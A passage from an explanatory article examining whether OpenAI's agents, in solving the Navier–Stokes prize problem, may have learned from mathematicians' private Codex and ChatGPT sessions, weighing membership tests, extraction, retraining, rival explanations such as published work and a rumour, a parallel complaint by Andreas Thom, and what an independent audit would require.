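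It is unknown whether any of the sessions were eligible for training. Business accounts are excluded by default, unlike personal ones. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* notes that it's unclear which kind Buckmaster had. He paid for his group's tools out of research funds, which is possible with either kind of account.

### What the tests could add

The model that solved the problem was internal, so at the time only OpenAI, or an auditor it gave access to, could have run any of the tests in the earlier sections. They would need the versions of the model that the agents used up to 5 September, because any version trained after Buckmaster and Alpöge published on 8 September may have learned from the public papers.

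A membership score on a single draft would be of little use. The best methods reached an AUC of only about 0.62 on real conversations, and these drafts are especially hard to test because the pair wrote much of the material with language models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Machine-written text tends to look like training data whether or not a model was trained on it.

Pooling a year of sessions would give a stronger signal, but far less evidence than the same number of independent chats, because the sessions all concern the same few equations. The pair also used Claude, and OpenAI would not normally have had those conversations, so their messages to Claude could serve as a control group with the same authors, subject and dates. The comparison would fail wherever they pasted the same draft into both tools, and they may have used the two for different tasks.

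Extraction would provide the most convincing evidence if a copy of the model from before 8 September reproduced a long passage from an unpublished draft. That would be close to proof, but a failed attempt would mean almost nothing. On 8 September, Alpöge mentioned that the pair had made puns about the names in one of their unpublished proofs, such as "smooth criminale". A name like that in the agents' messages from the week before would deserve an explanation, although a model could come up with the same pun by itself. If the pair release their drafts, anyone can compare them with OpenAI's published proof to look for odd notation or shared mistakes.

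Nobody has reported planting markers in the sessions, and it is too late to add them. But coding sessions often contain hashes, such as those that identify saved versions of a program, and OpenAI could rank these against newly generated alternatives. Each hash would probably have to occur many times for this to work.

All of these tests concern wording, but the complaint is about a strategy. Only retraining the model without the sessions would show directly whether they made a difference. OpenAI's representatives said that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science. At that price, ten attempts each with the original and retrained models would cost about $300 million, plus the cost of retraining, and would reveal only a large difference in the success rate. Counting how often each model proposes the key step of the strategy would be cheaper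 because it wouldn't require a full proof.

### Other explanations

The strategy has a published source in the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been constructing forced blowups for several years. Buckmaster credits them with the ideas behind his own approach. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet and could have found this work there.

Buckmaster wrote that the word "forced" was "a bright red flag" for him, because almost nobody else was taking that approach. The word is weak evidence about training data. The official statement of the prize problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force. OpenAI says it gave all four to separate groups of agents, so some agents would have worked on the forced problem whatever was in the training data.

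How the agents got from a rough force to a smooth one is a more telling question. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had blowups with rough forces, but the prize requires a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had closed that gap for the Euler equations but had not yet published their work. After reading their papers, the mathematician Terence Tao said that nothing in principle seemed to stop the method from being extended to Navier–Stokes, and that enormous computing power might make this possible. His remark makes it more plausible that OpenAI got its result through computation. But Tao was starting from Buckmaster and Alpöge's smooth-force result, so this doesn't show that the agents could have got from rough to smooth forces on their own.

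The rumour is another possible source, and nobody disputes that it set off the effort. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Knowing that a problem can be solved is valuable in itself, because it justifies spending millions of dollars on the problem. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for AI agents to find the flaw.

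It's less clear whether the rumour also carried a hint about the method. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace it, and eChai Ventures reproduces the posts. In the earliest version Glazer heard of, Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", meaning that smooth flows never blow up. Anyone who believed that would have looked in the wrong direction. But the economist Kevin Bryan, who called the suspicion about training unfair, wrote that OpenAI had followed a path based partly on rumours of a strategy that might work. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention such a tip. If Bryan is right, the idea could have reached OpenAI through people, and every test of the training data could come back negative even though the pair's work had helped.

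OpenAI's other defence is that the proofs differ. The Euler proofs clearly do, since OpenAI's agents produced a blowup with no outside force, which the pair had not published. Accounts of the Navier–Stokes proofs conflict. Altman wrote that "the approaches appear to be different". But according to eChai Ventures' summary of a Scientific American report, Bubeck granted at a press briefing that same evening that OpenAI's proof follows a similar method to the pair's. After a first look, Alpöge thought OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof resembled a different, unreleased Euler proof of the pair's.

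If Alpöge is right that the Codex sessions also held unpublished drafts, comparing OpenAI's proof with the published papers is not enough. Someone without a stake in the outcome would need to check that claim. Any resemblance could also arise because both sides started from the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Public work, a rumour and an extraordinary amount of computing are together enough to explain what happened, and nothing published so far shows that the Codex sessions were also needed. The suspicion rests mostly on timing, which the rumour explains at least as well as training does. But the sessions from before July may also have contributed, and OpenAI has not ruled this out.

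### Andreas Thom's question

A month earlier, the mathematician Andreas Thom of TU Dresden had asked OpenAI nearly the same question. On 1 August the company announced ten results by its Astra model, including the first example of a non-sofic group, an object in algebra that specialists had sought for decades. Thom had helped develop the method behind it with Gábor Kun. Thom and a colleague had also spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT.

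Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether those conversations had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". One of them, Mark Sellke, replied only "that did not happen". The exchange appears in The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*. After reading the more cautious wording in the Navier–Stokes announcement, Thom concluded that Sellke could only have been denying access, and called the reply dishonest. Sellke may instead have checked both possibilities and found nothing, but his reply gave no basis for either reading.

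Thom switched off training on 29 June, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). The setting doesn't apply to earlier chats, so some of the conversations may have been eligible for training. Thom was surprised that Astra had used this approach, since most researchers favoured methods based on quantum games. As with Navier–Stokes, though, the basic method had been published. A model that tries many approaches may well succeed with one that people consider unpromising.

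Thom works in Germany, so he may be better placed than Buckmaster to demand records. He could make a request under European data protection law and supply the text of his chats to help OpenAI find them. He also pointed out that a chat in his field can still reveal who wrote it after names are removed, because only a few people in the world might have a particular idea about non-sofic groups.

### What an investigation would need

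Live Science reports that Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, but none appears to have been published. In September, TNW listed what was still missing: the pair's subscription plans, the OpenAI products they had used, the terms that applied to their sessions, and the agents' logs.

An auditor should start with the account settings, because they are the easiest to check. If both accounts were excluded from training for the whole year and neither user had sent feedback, the sessions should never have entered a dataset, and the auditor would only need to confirm that the company had followed its own rules. If some sessions were eligible, the auditor could ask the company for the date of the newest user data used to train the model and its predecessors. Anything the pair typed after that date could not have been used in training.

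For the remaining sessions, the auditor could mask text from the drafts with the same filter OpenAI used, then search the datasets for it. A match would show that OpenAI had trained on the pair's work, which it has neither confirmed nor fully denied. It would not show whether the work made any difference. Finding no match would be reassuring only if OpenAI had also kept the sources of its synthetic data.

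The logs could help show what influenced the solution. While solving the problem, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI's staff carried ideas from one group to another. The researcher Dan Roberts, quoted in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, compared their role to a bumblebee's. An auditor could look for the first message proposing the crucial step and check what came just before it. If an agent had just opened a paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the published programme would be the likely source. If a staff member had suggested the step, the auditor could ask where that person got it. If nothing led up to the step, the model either worked it out or had learned it in training, and the logs could not show which.
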